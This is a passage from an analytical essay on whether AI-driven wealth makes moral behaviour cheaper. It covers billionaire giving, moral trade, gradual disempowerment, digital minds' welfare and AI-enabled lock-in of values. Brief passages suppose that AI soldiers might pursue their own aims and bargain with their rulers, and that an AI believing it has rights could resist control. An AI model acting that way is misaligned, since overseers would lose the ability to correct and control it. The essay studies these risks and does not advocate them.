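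Other sacrifices involve things that stay scarce however much people produce. Only one company can be first to sell a new product, and one politician's gain in power is usually another's loss. Land stays scarce too. Suppose the owner of a lakeside plot wants to leave it wild, but two buyers want to build there, one willing to pay $1 million and the other $900,000. The owner could sell for a little over $900,000. If AI makes everyone ten times richer, the buyers can offer ten times as much, so leaving the plot wild still costs the owner the same share of a typical fortune.

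Some of the most stubborn resistance in the earlier cases, such as the defence of whaling in Norway and Japan and the American bans on cultured meat, seems to have come from people who feared losing status or power more than money. A cheap and tasty substitute would not protect their status or power.

AI could also make the harmful option cheaper. Companies that design meat substitutes will compete with farms that use AI to breed faster-growing chickens and run barns with fewer workers, and robots that build solar farms can also dig coal. The cost of acting morally would then depend on whether costs fell further for the moral option or the harmful one. In whaling they fell further for the harmful option, because the steamship and the harpoon cannon more than made up for competition from kerosene.

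### Why richer people might give more away

Greater wealth might change behaviour even where no substitute exists. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out this argument and then questions it. They think advanced AI would very likely make the people who decide how society develops millions or even billions of times richer than we are today.

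Most people want things for themselves and also want, at least a little, to do good. Spending on oneself usually brings rapidly diminishing returns, since a second house adds less to a person's life than the first. Returns to doing good may diminish much more slowly, because the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first. At some level of wealth, then, people get more of what they want by giving away the next dollar than by keeping it.

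The notes in Forethought's *Better Futures*, which reprints the essay, express this as a formula with one term that flattens out and one that does not. A simple version is

U = log(c) + g/1,000,000

Here c is the number of dollars a person spends on themselves, g is the number they give away, and log is the natural logarithm. An extra dollar of personal spending adds about 1/c, which shrinks as c grows. An extra dollar given away always adds one millionth. The two are equal when c is a million, so this person keeps the first million dollars and gives away the rest.

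| Wealth | Spent on oneself | Given away | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $9 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $999 million | 99.9% |

The person has the same values in every row, and their behaviour changes completely only because the sacrifice becomes smaller. Someone who cared a thousandth as much about giving would keep the first billion dollars but still give away 99.9 per cent of a trillion. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill say that even a weak wish to do good could determine how almost all of a very large fortune is used.

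Their main doubt is that selfish desires may have no limit. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more shrines to their own image. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies as others collect stamps. Some people may also want bigger works of art than their rivals have, and no amount of resources could satisfy everyone who wants that.

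To see how much this matters, add a third term for s dollars spent on monuments to oneself:

U = log(c) + g/1,000,000 + s/900,000

A dollar spent on monuments now always adds slightly more than a dollar given away does. The billionaire spends $900,000 on ordinary comforts and the other $999.1 million on monuments, and gives nothing. If the last term were s/1,100,000, the billionaire would build no monuments and give away $999 million, as before.

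Few real people would be so extreme, since most would eventually tire of monuments, and perhaps of charity too. But the example shows that the argument depends on which wish people tire of most slowly, and that wish may not be generous. Even a generous wish may do little good. Many donors would keep supporting a favourite cause after learning that another did more good, and some people would devote a fortune to a mistaken ideology. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that abundance will probably raise the share of resources people spend altruistically, but they see no strong reason to expect that share to reach a majority.

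### What billionaires give now

Today's billionaires offer a rough test, because more money can hardly improve their daily lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at around $16 trillion. If it earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, they could give away $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give about $50 billion, roughly 6 per cent of that income.

Nobody counts billionaires' gifts worldwide, so the $50 billion is an inference. Moorhouse and MacAskill start from an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if their giving was proportional to their wealth, they gave $40 billion to $50 billion.

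Both wealth and giving have grown since then. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026) reports 3,428 billionaires with a combined $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier. Gioino's *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (2026) cites a lower total of $15.1 trillion from the research firm Altrata. Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle (2026) report that the 50 biggest American donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation.

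If all billionaires increased their giving by 35 per cent, they would give about $67.5 billion worldwide. That is 6.7 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return, using the Forbes total, or 8.9 per cent using Altrata's. If their giving stayed at $50 billion, it would be 5 per cent of the return on the Forbes total. The newer data therefore leave the original estimate roughly unchanged. The Forbes total actually rose by $4 trillion in a year, and even $67.5 billion is less than 2 per cent of that, though part of the rise came from newcomers to the list and a fall in share prices could reverse it.

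The American figure is also incomplete. ThinkAdvisor's *12 biggest US mega donors to charity in 2025* (2026) explains that the ranking leaves out several people who gave through their foundations, as well as MacKenzie Scott, who gave about $7 billion but did not share the details. Adding Scott would bring the total to around $29 billion, which is still small compared with the donors' wealth.

A few people give much of this money. Michael Bloomberg gave $4.3 billion in 2025, nearly a fifth of the top 50 donors' total, according to *Michael Bloomberg, biggest donor of 2025, tops Philanthropy 50 list* (Butler Eagle, 2026). By another count, MacKenzie Scott gave a third of the value of that year's largest American gifts, according to *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* (Lake, 2026). A 5 per cent return on the $839 billion that Forbes attributes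 to Elon Musk would be about $42 billion a year, not far below the estimated giving of all the world's billionaires.

Individuals' preferences will matter even more if wealth becomes more concentrated. Gioino reports that 29 people now hold 27.2 per cent of all billionaire wealth, whereas in 2017 the ten people with comparable fortunes held 7.2 per cent. Altrata's research director names AI as the main cause, though he warns that its effect is hard to measure.

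These figures may make billionaires look less generous than they are. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, and Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that gifts make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. The formula above leaves out saving, and someone who reinvests this year may give the money away later. But much of it will go to relatives. Altrata estimates that billionaires' spouses and children will receive $6.6 trillion within ten years, roughly ten times what billionaires would give to charity in that time at $67.5 billion a year.

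Power may be part of the explanation. Founders usually hold much of their wealth in company shares, so even if giving it away doesn't change their standard of living, it can mean giving up control, which AI cannot make plentiful.

Billionaires may also be a poor guide to how other people would behave, because people who care most about giving are perhaps less likely to become that rich. Ordinary people might be more generous if AI made them equally rich, but the little evidence on this is not encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that richer people do not generally give a larger share of what they have, and that within rich countries they may give a smaller share.

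### Patient altruists and the price of a happy future

An older argument for optimism does not require anyone to become more generous. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argues that competition favours the patient, although many people assume it favours the selfish. He thinks that people who care about the distant future will gradually come to control more of it. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves.

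Patient people save more, so their wealth grows faster. They may also have more children and put their political effort into institutions that will outlast them. As an invented example, suppose patient people own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. After about 240 years, they would own half the total.

Christiano thinks this has not happened so far partly because people and institutions pass on their values inaccurately. Children disagree with their parents, and new staff slowly move a foundation's views back towards the ordinary views of the people it hires from. Machines might pass on values much more accurately. Christiano also thinks that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic, because their selfish wishes mostly concern their own near future. Christiano suspects that altruists would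 create most of the value in the world even with 1 per cent of all resources, since selfish people have little reason to bring happy new lives into existence.

The weak point is the step from patience to altruism. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a patient person can be selfish or devoted to a bad cause. Influence that grows slowly would also come too late if people made the most important decisions soon and could not undo them. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, questions whether altruists would make the future go well even if they had outsized influence over it. In reply to a comment, Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, a possibility the argument does not address.

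A related worry is that people who use resources to make lives go well will lose out to rivals who put everything into growth. The researcher Carl Shulman responds by imagining two civilisations that spread through space using self-copying machines. A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy people can first expand just as fast as one that cares only about expanding, then turn to its aim once there is little left to claim.

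The second civilisation's machines would have to carry extra instructions, which Shulman suggests might take up a billionth of a machine's memory and slow its journey by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the machine would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and chance delays along the way would matter far more than that. The disadvantage could not keep growing for ever, because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies are within reach.

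Shulman's figures are guesses, and the plan works only if the machines keep their original aim while behaving exactly like their rivals for billions of years. Shulman thinks they could, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors. If that is right, competition would not necessarily prevent a happy future. But someone would still have to choose it, and people often neglect even cheap ways to reduce suffering, as British slaughterhouses neglected stunning.

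### Paying other people to act differently

People who care a lot about something can also make a deal with people who care little about it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible. In his main example, Victoria, a vegetarian, wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals do not matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. He finds meat only slightly more convenient, so he agrees, and each of them thinks the world is better for it. Victoria could also pay people to become vegetarians.

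Falling costs would make more of these deals affordable. Suppose that a million households would each want $200 a year to give up farmed chicken, and that 20,000 animal advocates can afford $1,000 each. The households want $200 million in total, but the advocates have only $20 million. If a better substitute reduces what each household wants to $10, the total falls to $10 million and the advocates can pay it. The payment is still needed because the households still prefer chicken. But once the price is low enough, a minority who object to farmed chicken can change what the majority eat without persuading them that eating it is wrong.

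Some governments already make deals like this. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) counts more than 140 similar swaps since. Britain's compensation to slave owners worked similarly, although the owners had to accept it and the enslaved people had no say.

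Private moral trade is rare, and Ord thinks a lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet. They could check on each other, or each could put down a deposit that they would lose by cheating. She also has to believe that he would not have given up meat anyway. No contract can settle that, and Paul himself may not know.

The law can get in the way too. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to pair donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity, on the theory that the donations would otherwise cancel out. It asked the Federal Election Commission for advice on the rules, but the commissioners split three to three, and the site closed before making any trades.

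Many people seem open to the idea. In the months before the 2024 election, Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans on deals in which political opponents would both redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were willing, even when the issue was abortion, though people with stronger views were less willing. The most common worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort at treating a belief as something to sell. These results may overstate people's willingness, since it is easier to say yes in a survey than to give up a donation to one's own side.

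Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral trade is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one. AI systems could find deals, negotiate them at almost no cost and perhaps write contracts that nobody could break. They imagine most people living in a pleasant but familiar society in our own galaxy, while a minority who want as much happiness as possible settle all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority could also pay for better treatment of digital minds if the majority did not care much either way.

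Such bargains work best when people want different things. If two groups both want as much of the universe as possible, as the collectors of galaxies do, one group's gain is the other's loss, so they have little to trade. Great wealth could make this more common, because people who have satisfied their modest wishes are left with their unlimited ones. Trade also requires that people with good values own something to trade, and that the majority does not ban what they want to buy. Florida, for example, bans the sale of cultured meat, so its cattle ranchers have no need to bargain with people who want to buy it.

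The same ability to bargain would allow extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays. Even without threats, paying people to stop harmful practices might tempt others to take up those practices in order to be paid. If people sometimes carry out their threats, the damage could be enormous. Suppose that 1 per cent of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and that a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good. The other 99 per cent then produces 99 units of good against 100 units of harm, so the world contains more harm than good. Laws already forbid many kinds of blackmail, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that lawmakers could easily ban all such threats while leaving people free to trade.

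## What AI could make costlier, and what could become fixed

If people treat others better when doing so requires less sacrifice, they may treat them worse when it requires more. AI could increase the sacrifice in at least two ways. Governments and companies might stop needing human workers, and so lose a reason to look after them. AI systems might also come to have interests that matter morally, and their owners would lose money by admitting it.

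### When rulers no longer need workers

Prussian mill owners could profit from freeing serfs because their equipment needed careful workers. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays on AI and society, argues that much of the good treatment ordinary people receive today depends on their being useful in this way. Governments need productive citizens to run the economy and the army, and companies need skilled staff who could leave for a rival. If AI did the work, power would depend on land, capital and control over AI. Governments might then resemble those of resource-rich countries, which tend to have worse institutions.

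Suppose that schooling a child costs a government $100,000 and later brings in $300,000 in extra tax. The government gains $200,000 by doing what it ought to do anyway. If AI takes over most paid work and the extra tax falls to $20,000, the same schooling leaves the government $80,000 worse off.

The essays cite ancient warfare as a precedent. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies. Once rulers needed large numbers of foot soldiers, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. AI might reverse that change by making foot soldiers unnecessary.

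*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. People influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions cannot run without them. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order to shoot. AI could replace people in all these roles without any AI system rebelling, because each company or government that adopts it gains an advantage over those that don't.

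Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable for a long time while losing their influence. They adapt a simulation in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every job. People might eventually struggle to afford even necessities if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

A very rich ruler might support everyone anyway, since it would cost little by then. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit, and that people without power should worry about any arrangement that depends on someone else's goodwill. The whole argument also depends on how far AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress.

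### Would voters protect themselves?

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) replies that this pessimism overlooks democracy. If AI displaced most workers, nearly all voters would demand redistribution to avoid starving. If the public then received a large share of the wealth, ordinary people would remain the economy's main customers, and companies would keep making what they want.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. The economic theory behind that comparison is about states that live on money from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners' cooperation. Even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over. Norway's government still answers to its voters despite the country's great oil wealth.

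They also doubt that human work must lose its value. Customers may pay extra for human service, and people could still earn good wages at tasks that AI systems are too valuable to use for, unless those systems compete with people for energy and other necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues had considered redistribution and thought it would move the problem elsewhere, because people who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than people whose taxes pay for it. The disagreement is therefore about whether elections would still decide who holds power. Goldstein and Salib cite a well-known theory that elites originally gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution and could not otherwise make a believable promise to share their wealth. An elite with AI soldiers and AI police might fear revolution much less.

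Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology could also give ordinary citizens more dangerous weapons, and that AI soldiers might have aims of their own and bargain with their rulers. Both are possible, but they would be grim things for democracy to depend on.

Rich countries already spend a lot on people who will never pay much tax, such as people with severe disabilities. Governments therefore have reasons other than usefulness to treat people decently, although these people's relatives vote and their care takes a small share of the budget. The liberal reply seems fairly strong for citizens of established democracies. It is much weaker for people who cannot vote, including everyone under a dictatorship.

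### Digital minds and their owners

Digital minds, if they ever exist, would probably also begin without votes. Nobody knows whether an AI system could have experiences. If some did, and they performed much of the world's work, treating them well might mean letting them refuse tasks or running fewer such systems. On the motivated-belief model, a society that relied on digital workers for almost everything would have a very strong motive to believe they feel nothing.

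Enslaved people in Jamaica helped bring about emancipation by rebelling. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that designers could create digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a kind of servitude, though it might still be wrong. Such workers would cause their owners no trouble, and the public would have no reason to ask whether they were being wronged.

Giving digital minds full political rights would also disadvantage people who own none. Goldstein and Salib note that AI systems are cheap to copy, so if each had a vote, they could soon outnumber humans, and anyone who could afford enough computers could create a majority. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the AI share of the vote, limiting copying or excluding systems that merely follow their owner's orders.

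AI companies already disagree about how to treat their models. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter morally, in the document it uses to shape Claude's character. In February 2026 it interviewed a retired model about its preferences and set up a blog for it. On 8 October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules on abuse of its models, which took effect on 12 November. The rules prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", but users may still get frustrated with Claude, criticize it and test it, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026).

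Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, had already attacked this approach in September, in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He argues that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness very likely requires a living body. In his view, Anthropic's reasoning is circular, because a model that learns from a text about its possible inner life will naturally talk as if it might have one. He worries most that an AI that thinks it has rights may be impossible to control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports that he has since called efforts to protect model welfare "very dangerous" and ruled them out at Microsoft for as long as he is there.

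Suleyman is right that such training makes a model's statements about itself poor evidence. But a company could also train a model to deny having feelings, and those denials would be equally poor evidence. The argument about control is separate, since it could be correct even if some AI systems are conscious. If both were true, treating those systems well would make people less safe as well as cost money, and a society could have an honest reason for refusing, alongside the self-serving ones.

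Anthropic's ban costs it very little revenue, because few customers pay for a chatbot so that they can be cruel to it. A country without whalers likewise gives up little by voting against whaling. Both companies sell the work of AI systems, and neither has yet had to choose between a large part of its income and the possible interests of its models.

Users seem more willing than Suleyman to see AI as conscious. TechSpot cites a 2024 survey of 300 Americans in which 67 per cent attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more often were more likely to do so. By contrast, people who eat more meat tend to underestimate animal suffering more. Perhaps chatbot users do not yet think that using a chatbot could harm it, so they have no need to excuse their behaviour by denying that it is conscious.

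### Why past agreement might not last

Moral progress may not continue on its own if AI raises some of the costs of acting morally. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to condemn slavery, value democracy and give women more rights. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three explanations for this convergence, none of which guarantees that it will continue.

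The spread of liberal values may have been partly an accident. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be far more authoritarian. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies and so help the societies that hold them prosper. But that advantage may depend on human labour, which AI could make worthless.

The remaining explanation is that countries and groups conform to avoid war and to trade more easily. The Mormon Church, for example, defended polygamy for decades while the American government pressed it to end the practice. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of it. This kind of pressure can spread bad values as easily as good ones, depending on who applies it.

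The trend also naturally looks good to people who acquired their values from it. Some of today's agreement may be shallow. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because both are useful for almost any purpose, but people who have plenty of both may find they disagree about what to do with them.

The economist Robin Hanson has a more general reason to doubt that wealth improves values. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultures once stayed adaptive (good at surviving and spreading) because maladaptive ones died out. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs soon suffered for them through war, famine and disease. Since then most of them have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one global elite culture. Wealth, health and peace now let even maladaptive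 cultures survive, while activists change customs faster than before. Hanson compares the result to a car whose driver can no longer steer well enough to stay on the road.

Low fertility is Hanson's main example. Small religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would double fifteen times in three centuries and reach nearly ten billion. But Hanson expects that its descendants would then grow rich and begin to drift too.

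Other posts describe where the drift might lead. *Wealth, Reason Weaken Culture* suggests that wealth and abstract argument weaken learned norms, so people fall back on older tendencies such as laziness, selfishness and short-sightedness. In *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, Hanson proposes that people today mistake their great wealth for high status and behave accordingly.

The argument explains why values might change without improving, but an adaptive culture is not necessarily a good one. Many of the peasant societies that Hanson describes as well adapted kept slaves or serfs. Hanson also admits that the obvious remedies, such as bringing back poverty and war, would be terrible. The argument bears on AI mainly because a rich society can afford to free its slaves at a loss, but can also survive a cruel or foolish custom that would have ruined a poorer one. If AI makes societies far richer,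 it may lower the cost of their moral mistakes as well as the cost of acting morally.

This seems to conflict with the intelligence curse, which is based on the assumption that societies that spend too much on their people will keep losing out to competitors. Both could be true at different times, because competition might be fierce while countries race to build AI and weak once one has won or all are secure.

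### How values could become fixed

So far, no group has managed to stop this kind of change for long. Founders die, their successors disagree, and wars and inventions upset their plans. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these obstacles. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They call a feature of the future locked in when the range of its possible long-run outcomes becomes much smaller.

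An institution that wanted to preserve its values would first store them in an AI system that understands them, with copies in many places and software to correct copying errors. It would then replace its human staff with AI systems that share those values. Because a system might change as it learned, the institution could restart an original copy and ask for its judgement on hard decisions. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

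The institution could also let several copies vote. If each of three copies misjudges a case 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. The method fails if all the copies share the same flaw. An institution with unrivalled military and economic power could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop rivals from emerging. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution might last for millions of years, but they claim only that this is feasible, provided people learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

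MacAskill describes several other ways in which values could become fixed:

- People might live indefinitely, as digital copies or through medicine. Inglehart and Welzel's theory of changing values relies on younger generations replacing older ones, so longer lives alone could slow moral change.
- Parents, companies or rulers might choose the values of new beings. A dictator who could design loyal subjects would have no need to spy on them.
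- People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake a religious or political belief.
- Defence might become much easier than attack, especially between distant stars. Whoever settled a star system first could then keep it for ever.

Lock-in could happen in stages. A government that can secure its power for ten years could use that time to develop ways of securing it for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and because of it the decisive moment could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. The same process could serve better ends. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of open reflection might secure time for a longer one.

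Goldstein and Salib object that no institution has ever been as dominant as this scenario requires, and that elections, courts and divided powers exist partly to prevent such dominance. They ask why rival groups in a democracy would agree to give up their chance of winning later. MacAskill would answer that a world government is unnecessary, since one country could make its own constitution permanent, or two could build a treaty into the AI systems that run their armies and police. A group that expects to lose the next election also has an obvious reason to make its preferred arrangements permanent now.

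### Before or after the cost falls

The timing of fixing values matters as much as the method. If a country adopted a permanent AI-enforced constitution while most of its people still ate farmed meat, they would probably include a right to farm animals, with the usual justifications. Ten years later, cultured meat might be cheap and good, and their children might no longer need those justifications. But the constitution would still contain them, and it would also protect the interests of any industry that had found a new use for animals.

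MacAskill says the liberal values of America's founders have lasted more than two centuries. Their constitution also protected slavery, and it took a civil war to remove that protection. If loyal AI systems had enforced the original text, neither the war nor the amendment that followed could have succeeded.

Waiting until costs have fallen has a different drawback. As some animal advocates fear, people could then follow a permanent ban on factory farming out of habit, without any belief behind it, and the ban might not cover digital minds or other beings that people later found profitable to use. Ending a practice does not by itself end the thinking behind it. In the cotton counties, for example, racial attitudes outlived slavery.

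The worst time to make values permanent would be just after acting morally had become more costly. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will replace workers before it brings other major changes, such as better ways for societies to coordinate. If so, those with power might write lasting rules just after human workers had lost their bargaining power and digital workers had become valuable. This could happen fairly soon. In *Is there anything we can do*, MacAskill gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years.

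Moral uncertainty gives people a reason to keep important rules open to change. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because voters can remove a bad government without knowing in advance which policies are best. But if rules stay open, later generations could repeal good laws as well as bad ones. A permanent ban on slavery seems better than one that each generation must win again. Perhaps the safest rules to make permanent are a few protections that almost everyone already accepts even when they are expensive.

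### What to look for by 2036

The cost-first and conviction-first accounts imply different outcomes over the next ten years, at least where AI greatly changes a cost.

| What to observe | Cost-first prediction | Conviction-first prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of migrant workers where AI replaces much of their work | They shrink more than elsewhere | They hold up about as well as elsewhere |
| Views of factory farming where a good substitute costs no more than meat | People become more critical after they switch | People become more critical first, then switch |
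| Concern for chickens where AI makes farmed chicken much cheaper | It falls | It stays the same or grows |
| Protection of AI systems that might have experiences | Companies grant only what costs them little | Some companies or governments accept large losses |

Migrant workers are a better test than citizens, because citizens who lose their jobs can vote for benefits out of self-interest. The test is informative only where human work has lost value, and wages may rise for some years before that happens. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators that would help show whether it has, including labour's share of national income, the share produced by AI and the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make.

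To test the prediction about meat, researchers could give a random half of 2,000 meat-eaters vouchers that make a good substitute cheap for a year, and survey everyone before and after. If 40 per cent of the voucher group and 30 per cent of the other group then thought factory farming wrong, the fall in cost would very likely have changed some minds. If the figure were 30 per cent in both groups, even though the voucher group had eaten far less meat, the cost-first account would be right about behaviour but wrong about belief, at least over a year.

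Moral concern for digital minds would be hard to explain by falling costs only if it required a substantial sacrifice. One example would be a company giving up 5% of its revenue so that its models could refuse work they seemed to dislike, without customers rewarding it. A ban on cruelty to chatbots would not count, because it would require little sacrifice.
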